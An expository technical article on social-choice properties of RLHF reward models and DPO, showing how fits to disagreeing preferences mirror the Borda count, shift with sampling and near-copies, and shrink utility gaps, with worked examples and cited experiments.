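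In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to reward models trained on data with hidden context, and they mention related work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. When the hidden context is the annotator's identity, the comparisons are votes by people who disagree, and fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election. Results that voting theorists had already proved about the Borda count therefore apply to reward models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gave a version of the proof without the penalty.

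### A test with a hidden variable

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1, and a hidden variable z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option's utility is a if a is below 0.8. Otherwise, it is 2a when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0. Every option's average utility is therefore a, so the best option on average is a = 1.

The Borda score behaves very differently, as we can calculate with opponents spread evenly over the interval. An option below 0.8 always beats the options below it, which are a share a of all opponents. When z = 0 it also beats the fifth of the options that lie above 0.8. This gives a Borda score of

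a + 0.1.

An option above 0.8 beats a share a of its opponents when z = 1. When z = 0 it loses to nearly everything and ties with the other options above 0.8, which is worth 0.1. Averaging the two cases gives

(a + 0.1)/2.

The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below a = 0.8, drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8, and then rises only to 0.55 at a = 1. The option at a = 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is the same as that of the option at a = 0.45.

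When the researchers trained an ordinary preference model on such comparisons, the learned utilities closely followed the Borda score and differed from the average utility. The experiment was designed to suit the theory, with a single input and simple utilities, so it confirms the mathematics but is much weaker evidence about large reward models, which have to generalise from a few comparisons to responses that nobody has judged.

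### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same likelihood, so it gives the same ordering.

To see why, start with the usual training objective. The developer wants a policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each response, that earns a high average reward r without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where a larger β keeps the model closer to it. The best policy has a known formula:

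π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to maximise that likelihood. The constant cancels because the likelihood depends only on differences between scores. DPO is therefore a Bradley–Terry fit in which each response's score is β times the logarithm of its policy ratio, π(y)/π_ref(y). Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the policy ratios rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, where the Borda scores are computed against opponents drawn from the distribution that supplied the responses. They add that a related method, identity preference optimisation, uses the Borda score itself as its objective.

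The ordering applies to the ratios, so the response with the highest ratio may not be the most probable. Suppose the reference policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people disagree as in the running example.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained, β = 1 | Ratio, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
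| C | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With β = 1, training raises B's probability by the largest factor, but A remains the most likely response because it started ahead. With β = 0.1, the policy produces B 93% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. This happens because dividing by β multiplies B's modest lead of 0.305 in the fitted scores by ten. A separately trained reward model with the same scores would lead to the same policies.

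### An incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward people for lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have the same incentive if they care how the trained model behaves.

The 60% group in the running example wants A to win, but B ranks first when everyone answers honestly. The group's members already choose A over both B and C, so they can do nothing more for A directly. But they can lower B's score by claiming to prefer C to B. Suppose half the group, 30% of the population, does this.

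| Comparison | Honest answers | After misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.7 |

B's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and C's rises from 0.20 to 0.35, so A moves into first place with an unchanged 0.60. In the fitted scores, B's lead of 0.31 over A becomes a lead of about 0.14 for A over B. The fit now ranks the options A, B, C, which is the group's honest order, because members of the group lied about a pair that doesn't include their favourite. A would have come first if any more than a third of the group had lied this way.

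Lying more can backfire. If the whole group claims to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. The other 40% of people, who like A least, can no longer make B win, but they can also claim to prefer C to B. C then wins with a score of 0.7, which is the worst result for the group that lied first.

Other voting rules share this problem. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner, any of three or more options can win, and no one voter dictates the result, then some voter has a reason to lie in some situation. Lehtinen (2007) distinguishes such strategic voting from adding a new option to manipulate a Borda count. In a reward dataset, the new option could be a near-copy of an existing response.

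To benefit from lying, annotators need some idea of how others will answer and which responses will appear together. One person in a large pool has little influence, so the danger is greater when a large group shares a goal. Nobody could detect them from the pooled data, because the misreported answers above are identical to honest answers from a population in which 30% rank the options A, B, C, another 30% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

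## How do the choice of comparisons and the form of the model change the result?

The fitted ranking matches the Borda count only if every option faces the same distribution of opponents, and the Borda scores depend on that distribution. Two developers who question the same population about the same options can therefore get different rankings, even with unlimited data on every pair. Reward models complicate this further because they calculate scores from features and can't set each response's score independently.

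### Comparing one pair more often

In the running example, suppose people compare A with B k times for every comparison of A with C and every comparison of B with C. To find the k at which A and B tie, give both the same fitted probability f of beating C. C wins 0.4 of its two comparisons per round, so 2(1 − f) = 0.4 and f = 0.8. The win equation for A is then

0.5k + 0.8 = 0.6k + 0.6,

which gives k = 2. A and B tie when people compare them exactly twice as often as each other pair, and A leads if they do so more often.

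| A–B comparisons per comparison of each other pair | A–B share of all comparisons | Limiting gap a − b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.76 |
| 1 | 33% | −0.31 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 67% | +0.19 |
| 8 | 80% | +0.29 |

The pooled choice probabilities are the same in every row, and only the weights in the KL projection change. As the A–B share grows, the gap approaches the log-odds of that pair on its own, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

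The same thing happens when some options simply turn up more often than others. If the design draws both options independently from a distribution D, B's lead over A in Borda score is

−0.1 D(A) − 0.1 D(B) + 0.4 D(C) = 0.5 D(C) − 0.1.

So B comes first exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. B's only advantage over A is that it always beats C, and this matters less when C is rare. In a reward dataset, the responses usually come from a language model. If a developer switches to a better model, or filters out weak responses before labelling, C may become rare enough for A to overtake B, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

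### Win rates against different opponents

When options face different opponents, their raw win rates no longer predict the fitted order. Suppose one person picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time. Y is compared with Z twice as often as with X, and X is never compared with Z. X wins 60% of its comparisons, and Y wins (0.4 + 1.8)/3, or 73%. The fit still places X above Y by 0.41, which is correct, because Y's higher win rate comes from its comparisons with Z, a weak opponent. Zermelo wanted this adjustment for unbalanced chess tournaments.

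The adjustment relies on log-odds adding up along a chain of comparisons. In a mixed population they generally don't, and the result can be much worse than a wrong order between two closely matched options. Take four options and three types:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 80% | X, W, Z, Y |
| 10% | W, Z, Y, X |
| 10% | Y, X, W, Z |

Suppose everyone prefers W to Z, but people compare only X with W, X with Y, and Z with Y. X beats W 90% of the time, Z beats Y 90% of the time, and X beats Y 80% of the time. These comparisons form no loop, so the fit reproduces all three probabilities exactly. In odds, Z is 9 times as strong as Y, Y is a quarter as strong as X, and X is 9 times as strong as W. Multiplying these gives odds of about 20 to 1 that Z beats W, even though Z would always lose to W.

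Adding direct comparisons of W and Z helps, but Z stays ahead until people compare them about a quarter as often as each of the other three pairs. Giving the two remaining pairs a very small share of comparisons barely changes this threshold, so comparing every pair is not enough to put W ahead. An unrestricted fit respects unanimous preferences when the options face the same opponents, but it isn't guaranteed to do so under an arbitrary comparison design.

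### A ridge penalty and rare options

When the design draws options at unequal rates, a ridge penalty is sure to preserve the Borda order only if it weights each option by D. An ordinary penalty doesn't. With (λ/2) Σ s(a)² added to the average loss, the condition for the minimum becomes

Borda(a) = F(s(a)) + λ s(a) / (2D(a)),

where F(t) is again the fitted probability that an option with score t beats a random opponent. The smaller D(a) is, the harder the penalty pulls that option's score towards zero.

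Suppose the design in the running example draws A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The Borda scores are then 0.54 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.39 for C. Without a penalty, B's fitted score is 0.21 higher than A's. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, A leads, with a fitted score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. The order changes at λ ≈ 0.09.

### A small change in sampling

The running example uses error-free choices and large changes in sampling. Shirali and colleagues give an example with noisy choices and a much smaller change. Two types of equal size have these utilities for three responses:

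| Response | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 |

The design draws y₁ and y₂ equally often. Raising the share of y₃ from 2% to 4% moves y₁ above y₂ because y₂ beats y₁ only 50.2% of the time, while y₁ beats y₃ 57% of the time and y₂ beats y₃ 52% of the time. The results against y₃ count more as its share rises, and the order changes when that share reaches about 3.7%.

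The Borda margins in this example are small. y₂ leads by 0.001 when the share of y₃ is 0.02, and y₁ leads by even less when it is 0.04, so a real dataset would probably not show either order reliably. If all three responses are equally common, y₁ leads by 0.017. With the same equal sampling, halving every utility difference, which makes everyone's choices noisier, puts y₂ back in front.

Shirali and colleagues also look for the effect in survey data, using a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculate Borda scores for the four answers. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changes which one comes first. This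 result is calculated from fitted utilities, since respondents never compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers selected the question. Still, it shows that ordinary political differences between groups can be enough for a reversal.

### Near-copies

Adding options that resemble existing ones also changes the distribution of opponents. Suppose a dataset for the running example contains extra copies of A, everyone is indifferent between the copies, and people compare every pair equally often.

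| Extra copies of A | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Limiting gap a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.32 | +0.07 |

With two copies there is a tie, and with three A ranks first. Each copy adds an opponent that beats B 60% of the time but beats A at most half the time.

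Three extra copies of B also put A first, so copying an option does not always help it. Under the earlier rule, B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and copies of either A or B reduce C's share. Someone who wants B to win would do better to add copies of C, because B always beats them.

Halpern and colleagues explain why near-copies are common in reward data. A language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. The number of wordings in the dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, so it is weak evidence of what people want. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to deal with.

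Procaccia and colleagues turn this concern into a formal requirement. They describe each response by a vector of features, measure similarity by the distance between vectors, and assume that each person's utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two responses scores within δ of each other. The requirement applies to the fit in the limit of infinite data, because with finite data a near-copy could add useful information.

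They prove that the usual fit with a ridge penalty fails this test. Their counterexample has three types:

| Share of people | Ranking | Borda points before | Borda points after copying the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c | a: 1.59 | a: 2.04 |
| 30% | c, a, b | b: 1.50 | b: 2.14 |
| 30% | b, c, a | c: 1.41 | c: 1.91 |

Each person's utilities are the logarithms of 100, 10 and 1, from best to worst, and each option's points include a half for its tie with itself. Copying c moves b ahead of a, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. Option c stays last. An exact copy is at distance zero from the original, so the method fails for every choice of ε.

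### Weighting responses by similarity

Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. Let S be the space of all possible responses, and let w(x) be the fraction of S that lies closer to x than to any other response in the dataset. The weighted fit minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x over y) log σ(s(x) − s(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) s(x)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs. This is the loss for a design that draws responses independently with probabilities w. Because the penalty carries the same weights, the fitted ranking is the Borda ranking against opponents drawn from w, whatever the value of λ.

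A two-dimensional example shows how a near-copy changes the weights. If S is a square with sides of length 1 and the dataset has responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight of the one at (1, 1) to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. As the copy moves closer to the original, the pair's total weight approaches the original's and the other weights stop changing. People's choices also become the same for both responses, so the loss barely changes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting change in the scores is at most proportional to the square root of the distance between the copy and the original, which makes the weighted fit robust to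 near-copies.

The method removes the dependence on the number of copies, but the result now depends on how the developer measures similarity. In the running example, B still comes first exactly when C's weight is above a fifth. If C's region covers 25% of the response space under one set of features and 15% under another, the weighted fit ranks B first under the first set and A first under the second. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee generally holds relative to a fixed geometry, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as close.

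### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods with simulated annotators. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to describe Paris with a focus on food, art or romance, and then had the same model choose between pairs of descriptions while playing one of three kinds of visitor:

| Share of visitors | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
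| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

For a second dataset, the researchers added "restaurants" as a fourth focus, which raised the expected share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network to score texts from their numerical representations and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

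With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest in the dataset with added restaurants. With the weighted fit, the average scores for the three topics were about the same in both datasets. When the researchers repeated the weighted fit with a different definition of the response space, romance still had the highest average score in both datasets.

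Simple arithmetic predicts the change in the standard fit. If every visitor followed the table without error, romance would earn 1.1 Borda points against the other two topics, and art 1.0. Counting food twice raises romance to 1.5 and art to 1.7. The experiment shows that the effect still occurs when almost every response appears in only one comparison and a network has to generalise from similar texts, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers chose a population in which near-copies would matter, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

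### When a reward must be linear in features

The results so far allow each option its own score. A reward model instead calculates scores from features, which limits the rankings it can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example with three responses and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. If the reward is a multiple of that feature, it can produce only two of the six possible strict rankings, and neither puts the middle response first.

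*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting the form of the model can make a fit contradict a preference that everybody shares. The paper uses linear rewards, where each response has a known vector of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. One way to build such a model is to take the features from a pretrained language model and learn only the weights. In the paper's example, each person's ranking also comes from a linear utility, and people compare all pairs equally often.

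The example has three responses, K, M and N, each with a close neighbour. The table uses specific values for the distances and the sizes of the two groups, and its last column gives the best-fitting linear reward.

| Response | Features | Rank for two-thirds of people | Rank for one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| K′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| M | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
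| M′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| N′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| N | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers N′ to N, but the fit scores N′ lower and gives it a 49% chance of beating N. The fitted weights are about 0.42 on the first feature and 0.09 on the second. N′ would score higher than N only if the second weight were more than twice the first.

The other comparisons prevent this. Two-thirds of people prefer the K pair to the M pair, the M pair to the N pair, and the K pair to the N pair. The best-fitting scores for such data space the three pairs about evenly. The gap between K and M is the first weight and the gap between M and N is the sum of both weights, so even spacing requires a second weight near zero. Twelve of the fifteen comparisons are between members of different pairs, whose features differ greatly. N and N′ are so close together that ordering them correctly would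 reduce the loss very little.

In an unrestricted fit, N′ can move above N without pushing any other gap in the wrong direction. N′ wins 2.33 of its five comparisons on average and N wins 1.33, so N′ ranks higher by the Borda theorem. Ge and colleagues prove that the linear failure occurs for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their published proof mistakenly gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), which would rank N above N′. Nasipuri and colleagues note this error and say that the result holds once it is corrected. In the example above, the weights (1, 4) produce the larger group's ranking.

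*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why disagreement matters here. When people disagree about a comparison, a very large score gap in either direction produces a high loss, because some of them will choose the other way. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights, as a fixed cap would, and within that limit the fit prioritizes the comparisons that reduce the loss most. The paper also shows that an explicit cap on the weights can produce the same failure with only one person, so a developer who restricts a reward model's weights for other reasons could see it even without disagreement.

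### Richer models and better data

A more flexible reward function can stop the fit from reversing a unanimous preference on a given set of responses. With two features and three responses that don't lie on a line, a linear reward can already produce any score gaps, so the reversal needs at least four responses. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some dataset still causes the reversal. Their construction for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the size of the parameters.

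These worst cases require the responses to be placed very precisely. They rule out a general guarantee but give little evidence of how often a large reward model makes such errors. Unanimity among hundreds of annotators is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer collects a judgement under each. One response could then be both more helpful and less harmful than another, yet receive a lower reward.

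They also find that the choice of comparisons can remedy this. Under a linear reward, the preference between two responses depends on the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. If the directions are spread uniformly and all the lengths are equal, the linear fit respects unanimous preferences under their assumptions, even for pairs that nobody compared, though it can still contradict majority preferences. No difference is then so short, or its direction so rare, that the fit neglects it, as it neglected the difference from N to N′. Real responses won't be arranged this way on their own, so the result is a reason to select or reweight comparisons.

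Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They allow each response its own adjustment to its linear score, and calculate the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores respect unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as their method can keep consistent. A developer can't use these adjustments for new responses, so a second version of the method also penalises errors in the linear part alone. On a dataset of preferences about deliberation, this version's linear reward violated 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit did.

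### Adding features exposes more disagreement

The features also determine which disagreements the model can register at all. If two responses have identical features, they must receive the same score, and any disagreement between them is invisible to the fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split the loss from misfit into two parts. Average the pooled choice probabilities over all pairs that look the same to the model, and call the result p̃. With p for the true pooled probability and f for the fitted one,

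average KL(p‖f) = average KL(p‖p̃) + average KL(p̃‖f).

The first term on the right, the embedding loss, is the information lost because the features don't distinguish some responses. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far a single set of scores is from reproducing the probabilities that can be determined from the features.

In the running example with equal sampling, we can calculate both terms for features of increasing detail, using the best scores in each case:

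| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss (nats) | Agreement cost (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 |
| C from the other two | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| All three options | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

If the features don't distinguish A from B, the model has to fit only one probability, the 80% rate at which people prefer an A-or-B option to C, and it can do so perfectly. If the features do distinguish them, the model has to fit three probabilities, and no set of scores can match all three. An analyst who looked only at how closely the model fits its probabilities would conclude that the better features had made it worse.

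Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, as features become more detailed, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that the best level of detail may lie in between. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

But the limiting fit alone can't explain that pattern. If the final step from features to scores can be any function, it can ignore an added feature, so with unlimited data, adding features never raises the lowest achievable loss. In the table, that loss falls at every step. Where adding features did increase the total, the cause must be finite data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

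## How much does disagreement shrink the fitted gaps?

When people disagree, the fitted gap between two options is usually smaller than the average of each person's gap. Statisticians call this attenuation. It occurs even with only two options, where the fit is exact and the fitted gap is the log-odds of the pooled choice probability.

Suppose the utility gap in favour of a is 2.5 for half the population and −1.5 for the other half, so the average gap is 0.5. The first half chooses a 92.4% of the time and the second half 18.2% of the time, so the pooled probability is 55.3%. Its log-odds are 0.21, less than half the average gap.

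This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Someone with the average gap of 0.5 would choose option a 62.2% of the time. Raising the gap to 2.5 adds 30 percentage points, while lowering it to −1.5 subtracts 44. The two groups are equally far from the average gap, but the group below it has more effect on the pooled probability.

The fitted gap can shrink even when everyone prefers the same option. If half of people have a gap of 1 in favour of a and the other half have a gap of 5, the average gap is 3. The pooled probability of choosing a is 86.2%, which gives a fitted gap of 1.83.

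### When everyone's gap shifts equally

Suppose a developer improves option a in a way that everyone values equally. Each person's gap is g + u, where g is the average gap and u is that person's deviation from it, so the improvement raises g and leaves every u unchanged. Let p = σ(g + u) be a person's probability of choosing a, m the average of p, and ℓ = log(m/(1 − m)) the fitted gap.

The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so m rises with g at a rate equal to the average of p(1 − p). This is the average of p minus the average of p². Since the average of p² is m² + Var(p), the rate is

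m(1 − m) − Var(p).

Each unit of change in m moves the log-odds by 1/(m(1 − m)). Multiplying the two gives

dℓ/dg = 1 − Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for a population split into two equal halves, and the same algebra works for any distribution of u. In the example above, Var(p) is 0.138 and m(1 − m) is 0.247, so the slope is 0.44. Raising everyone's gap by 0.1 raises the fitted gap by about 0.044.

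A single answer from a random person, coded as 1 for a and 0 for b, has variance m(1 − m). Var(p) of this comes from differences between people, and the rest comes from noise in each person's own choices. The slope is therefore the share of the variance due to individual noise. It is 1 if everyone has the same probability of choosing a, and 0 if everyone is certain of their choice. Everyone is certain in the running example with A, B and C, so making A slightly better for everyone would change nobody's answer.

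The identity also implies that attenuation is guaranteed when the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is zero, the pooled probability is exactly 0.5, so the fitted gap is also zero. As the average moves away from zero, the fitted gap moves in the same direction with a slope of less than 1, so it has the same sign as the average gap but is smaller in magnitude.

### How strong is the shrinkage?

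Take two types of equal size with gaps g + d and g − d. At g = 0, their probabilities of choosing a are σ(d) and σ(−d), which differ by tanh(d/2). The variance of two equally likely values is a quarter of their squared difference, and m(1 − m) is also a quarter. Near a tie, the slope is therefore

1 − tanh²(d/2).

With d = 2 this is 0.42, which predicts a fitted gap of 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, as in the example.

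Further from a tie, the proportion lost changes. Adding up the two probabilities gives an exact formula,

ℓ = g + log[ (cosh d + e^g) / (1 + e^g cosh d) ],

where cosh d is the average of e^d and e^(−d). For d = 2 it gives these values:

| Average gap g | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 53% |
| 4 | 2.74 | 68% |
| 6 | 4.68 | 78% |

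As g grows, the shortfall approaches log cosh d, or 1.33 here, and stops increasing. Close contests lose the largest share of their gap.

If the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation τ, the pooled log-odds have no simple exact formula. Zeger, Liang and Albert published the standard approximation in 1988. As Waite and Woods (2014), in *Designs for generalized linear models with random block effects*, set it out,

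ℓ ≈ g / √(1 + c²τ²), where c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588.

The next table compares the two kinds of population near a tie. For two equal types, the standard deviation is d.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Two equal types | Normal, approximation | Normal, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The approximation slightly understates the shrinkage, but this error is much smaller than the difference between the two populations, especially when opinions are far apart. A normal population always includes some nearly indifferent people, whose answers still change when an option improves, while a population split into two distant camps has no such people. Calculating the shrinkage therefore requires the shape of the distribution of people's gaps as well as its standard deviation.

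For one family of distributions, the shrinkage is exactly proportional. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) describes the bridge distribution, which Wang and Louis introduced in 2003. It has a parameter φ between 0 and 1 and the density

sin(φπ) / (2π [cosh(φu) + cos(φπ)]).

If people's deviations u follow this distribution, the pooled log-odds are φg for every g. With φ = 0.5, the deviations have a standard deviation of about 3.1, and every fitted gap is half the average gap.

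### Omitted variables in logistic regression

Medical statisticians studied the same effect long before anyone trained a reward model. In a clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst may fit a logistic regression that leaves out some of the differences between patients that affect the outcome. The omitted difference corresponds to a person's type, and the treatment corresponds to the improvement to option a.

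Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi derived an approximation for the resulting bias in 1984. *Meta-analysis under imbalance in measurement of confounders in cohort studies* summarises their result for logistic models. When the omitted variable is independent of the treatment and has a weak effect, the estimated treatment effect is too close to zero. *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* (Neuhaus and Jewell, 1991) showed that the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the function that links probabilities to the model's linear scale. Randomising the treatment doesn't remove the bias, because it arises even when the omitted variable is unrelated to who receives the treatment.

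Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) illustrate this shrinkage with an example in *Making apples from oranges*. A patient's log-odds of the outcome are C without treatment and C + log 10 with it, where C is spread evenly across patients between −10 and 10. Treatment multiplies every patient's odds by ten, but the pooled odds rise only from 1 to about 1.6, because most patients are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, whether or not they are treated. On the log-odds scale, an effect of 2.30 for each patient becomes 0.47 for the population.

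The treatment turns a probability x into 10x/(1 + 9x). This curve bends downwards, so the average probability after treatment is lower than if every patient had started at the average. Two patients with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 end up at 0.53 and 0.99, which average 0.76, but a patient who started at 0.5 would end up at 0.91. Unlike the slope identity, which describes small changes, this argument covers changes of any size.

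Daniel and colleagues insist that the two effects are answers to different questions, so neither is a mistaken version of the other. The same applies to preferences. A fitted gap of 0.21 correctly describes how often a random person chooses a, and is an underestimate only if someone reads it as the average person's utility gap.

### A test on AI judges

Liu and colleagues tested the two-type formula on language models acting as judges. Each judge reads two responses to a question and picks the better one. Many judges favour whichever response comes first, and the strength of this habit varies greatly. The researchers model a judge's log-odds of choosing a response as

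γx + β if it comes first, and γx − β if it comes second,

where x is the response's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is the position effect. If each order is equally common and the analyst ignores it, the judge's answers look like those of two equal types with gaps γx + β and γx − β.

The formula then predicts that the fitted sensitivity near a tie will be γ(1 − D²), where D = tanh(β/2). D is easy to observe: it is the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first response, minus the share in which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first response in 90% of such pairs has D = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity should be 36% of the true value.

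The main test used 18 judges and 990 questions. The researchers estimated each judge's position effect and the quality scores on 594 of the questions. They then held the scores fixed and, on another 198 questions, estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without its position effect. The ratio of the two estimates was positive and finite for 15 of the judges. Across these 15, the logs of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratio averaged 1.03 times the predicted one (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08). For Llama-4-Scout, one of the most affected judges, the estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the model included its position effect.

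The common precaution of showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers keeps position from favouring either response overall, but it also creates the half-and-half mixture that causes the attenuation. With averaged answers, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was still only 54% of the value adjusted for position.

This test uses display order as the hidden variable in place of differences in taste. Order has two values, which shift a judge's log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, and it is known for every comparison. Human preferences rarely split into two groups with equal and opposite effects, and nobody records a person's utilities. The results are strong evidence that the formula works in real data when its conditions hold, but they don't measure how much human disagreement shrinks a reward model's gaps.

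### When the fitted gap is larger than the average gap

Attenuation is also certain when all the gaps have the same sign, because the logistic curve only bends one way on each side of zero. Exceptions require people on both sides and a lopsided distribution. Suppose 90% of people have a gap of 3 in favour of a, and 10% have a gap of 20 in favour of b. The average gap is

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7.

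The majority chooses *a* 95.3% of the time and the minority almost never does. The pooled probability of choosing *a* is 85.7%, which gives a fitted gap of 1.79, more than twice the average gap.

An answer can only be a or b, so a very strong preference affects the data barely more than a fairly strong one. If the minority's gap were 5 instead of 20, the average gap would be 2.2, but the fitted gap would still be 1.80. The fitted gap exceeds the average when the minority's gap is larger than about 9.

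The slope identity still holds here. If we lower everyone's gap by 0.7, the average becomes zero, but the fitted gap is still 1.50 because the distribution is lopsided. Raising everyone's gap by 0.7 again adds only 0.29 to the fitted gap, which is the usual attenuation.

A change that affects people unequally can also move the fitted gap by more than the average change. Each person's shift counts in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest for people close to indifference. Suppose half the population is indifferent between a and b and the other half is certain to choose b. If a change to a raises the gap by 1 for the first group and by nothing for the second, the average gap rises by 0.5 and the fitted gap by 0.55.

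*On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (Stanghellini and Doretti, 2018) gives an exact formula for the case where a hidden variable has two values. Its first term is the attenuated common effect. A second term appears if the two groups respond differently to the change, and a third if the change alters the proportions of the groups. The third term matters for preference data when different people judge different pairs. If the improved version of a response goes to a new pool of annotators, the fitted gap reflects both the improvement and the change of annotators, and can move in either direction.

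### Unequal shrinkage with several options

If every pair's gap shrank by the same factor, the fitted scores would be average utilities on a smaller scale. This happens under the bridge distribution when φ is the same for every pair. The pooled log-odds then sum to zero around every loop, so a single Bradley–Terry model fits them exactly.

People usually disagree more about some pairs than about others, so in the normal approximation τ, and therefore the divisor, varies from pair to pair. Suppose everyone gives response Z a utility of 0 and response Y a utility of 1, while half give response X a utility of 4 and half give it 0. The average utilities of X, Y and Z are then 2, 1 and 0, which are equally spaced.

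| Comparison | Average gap | Pooled probability | Pooled log-odds | Limiting fit, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 0.611 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Y over Z | 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| X over Z | 2 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

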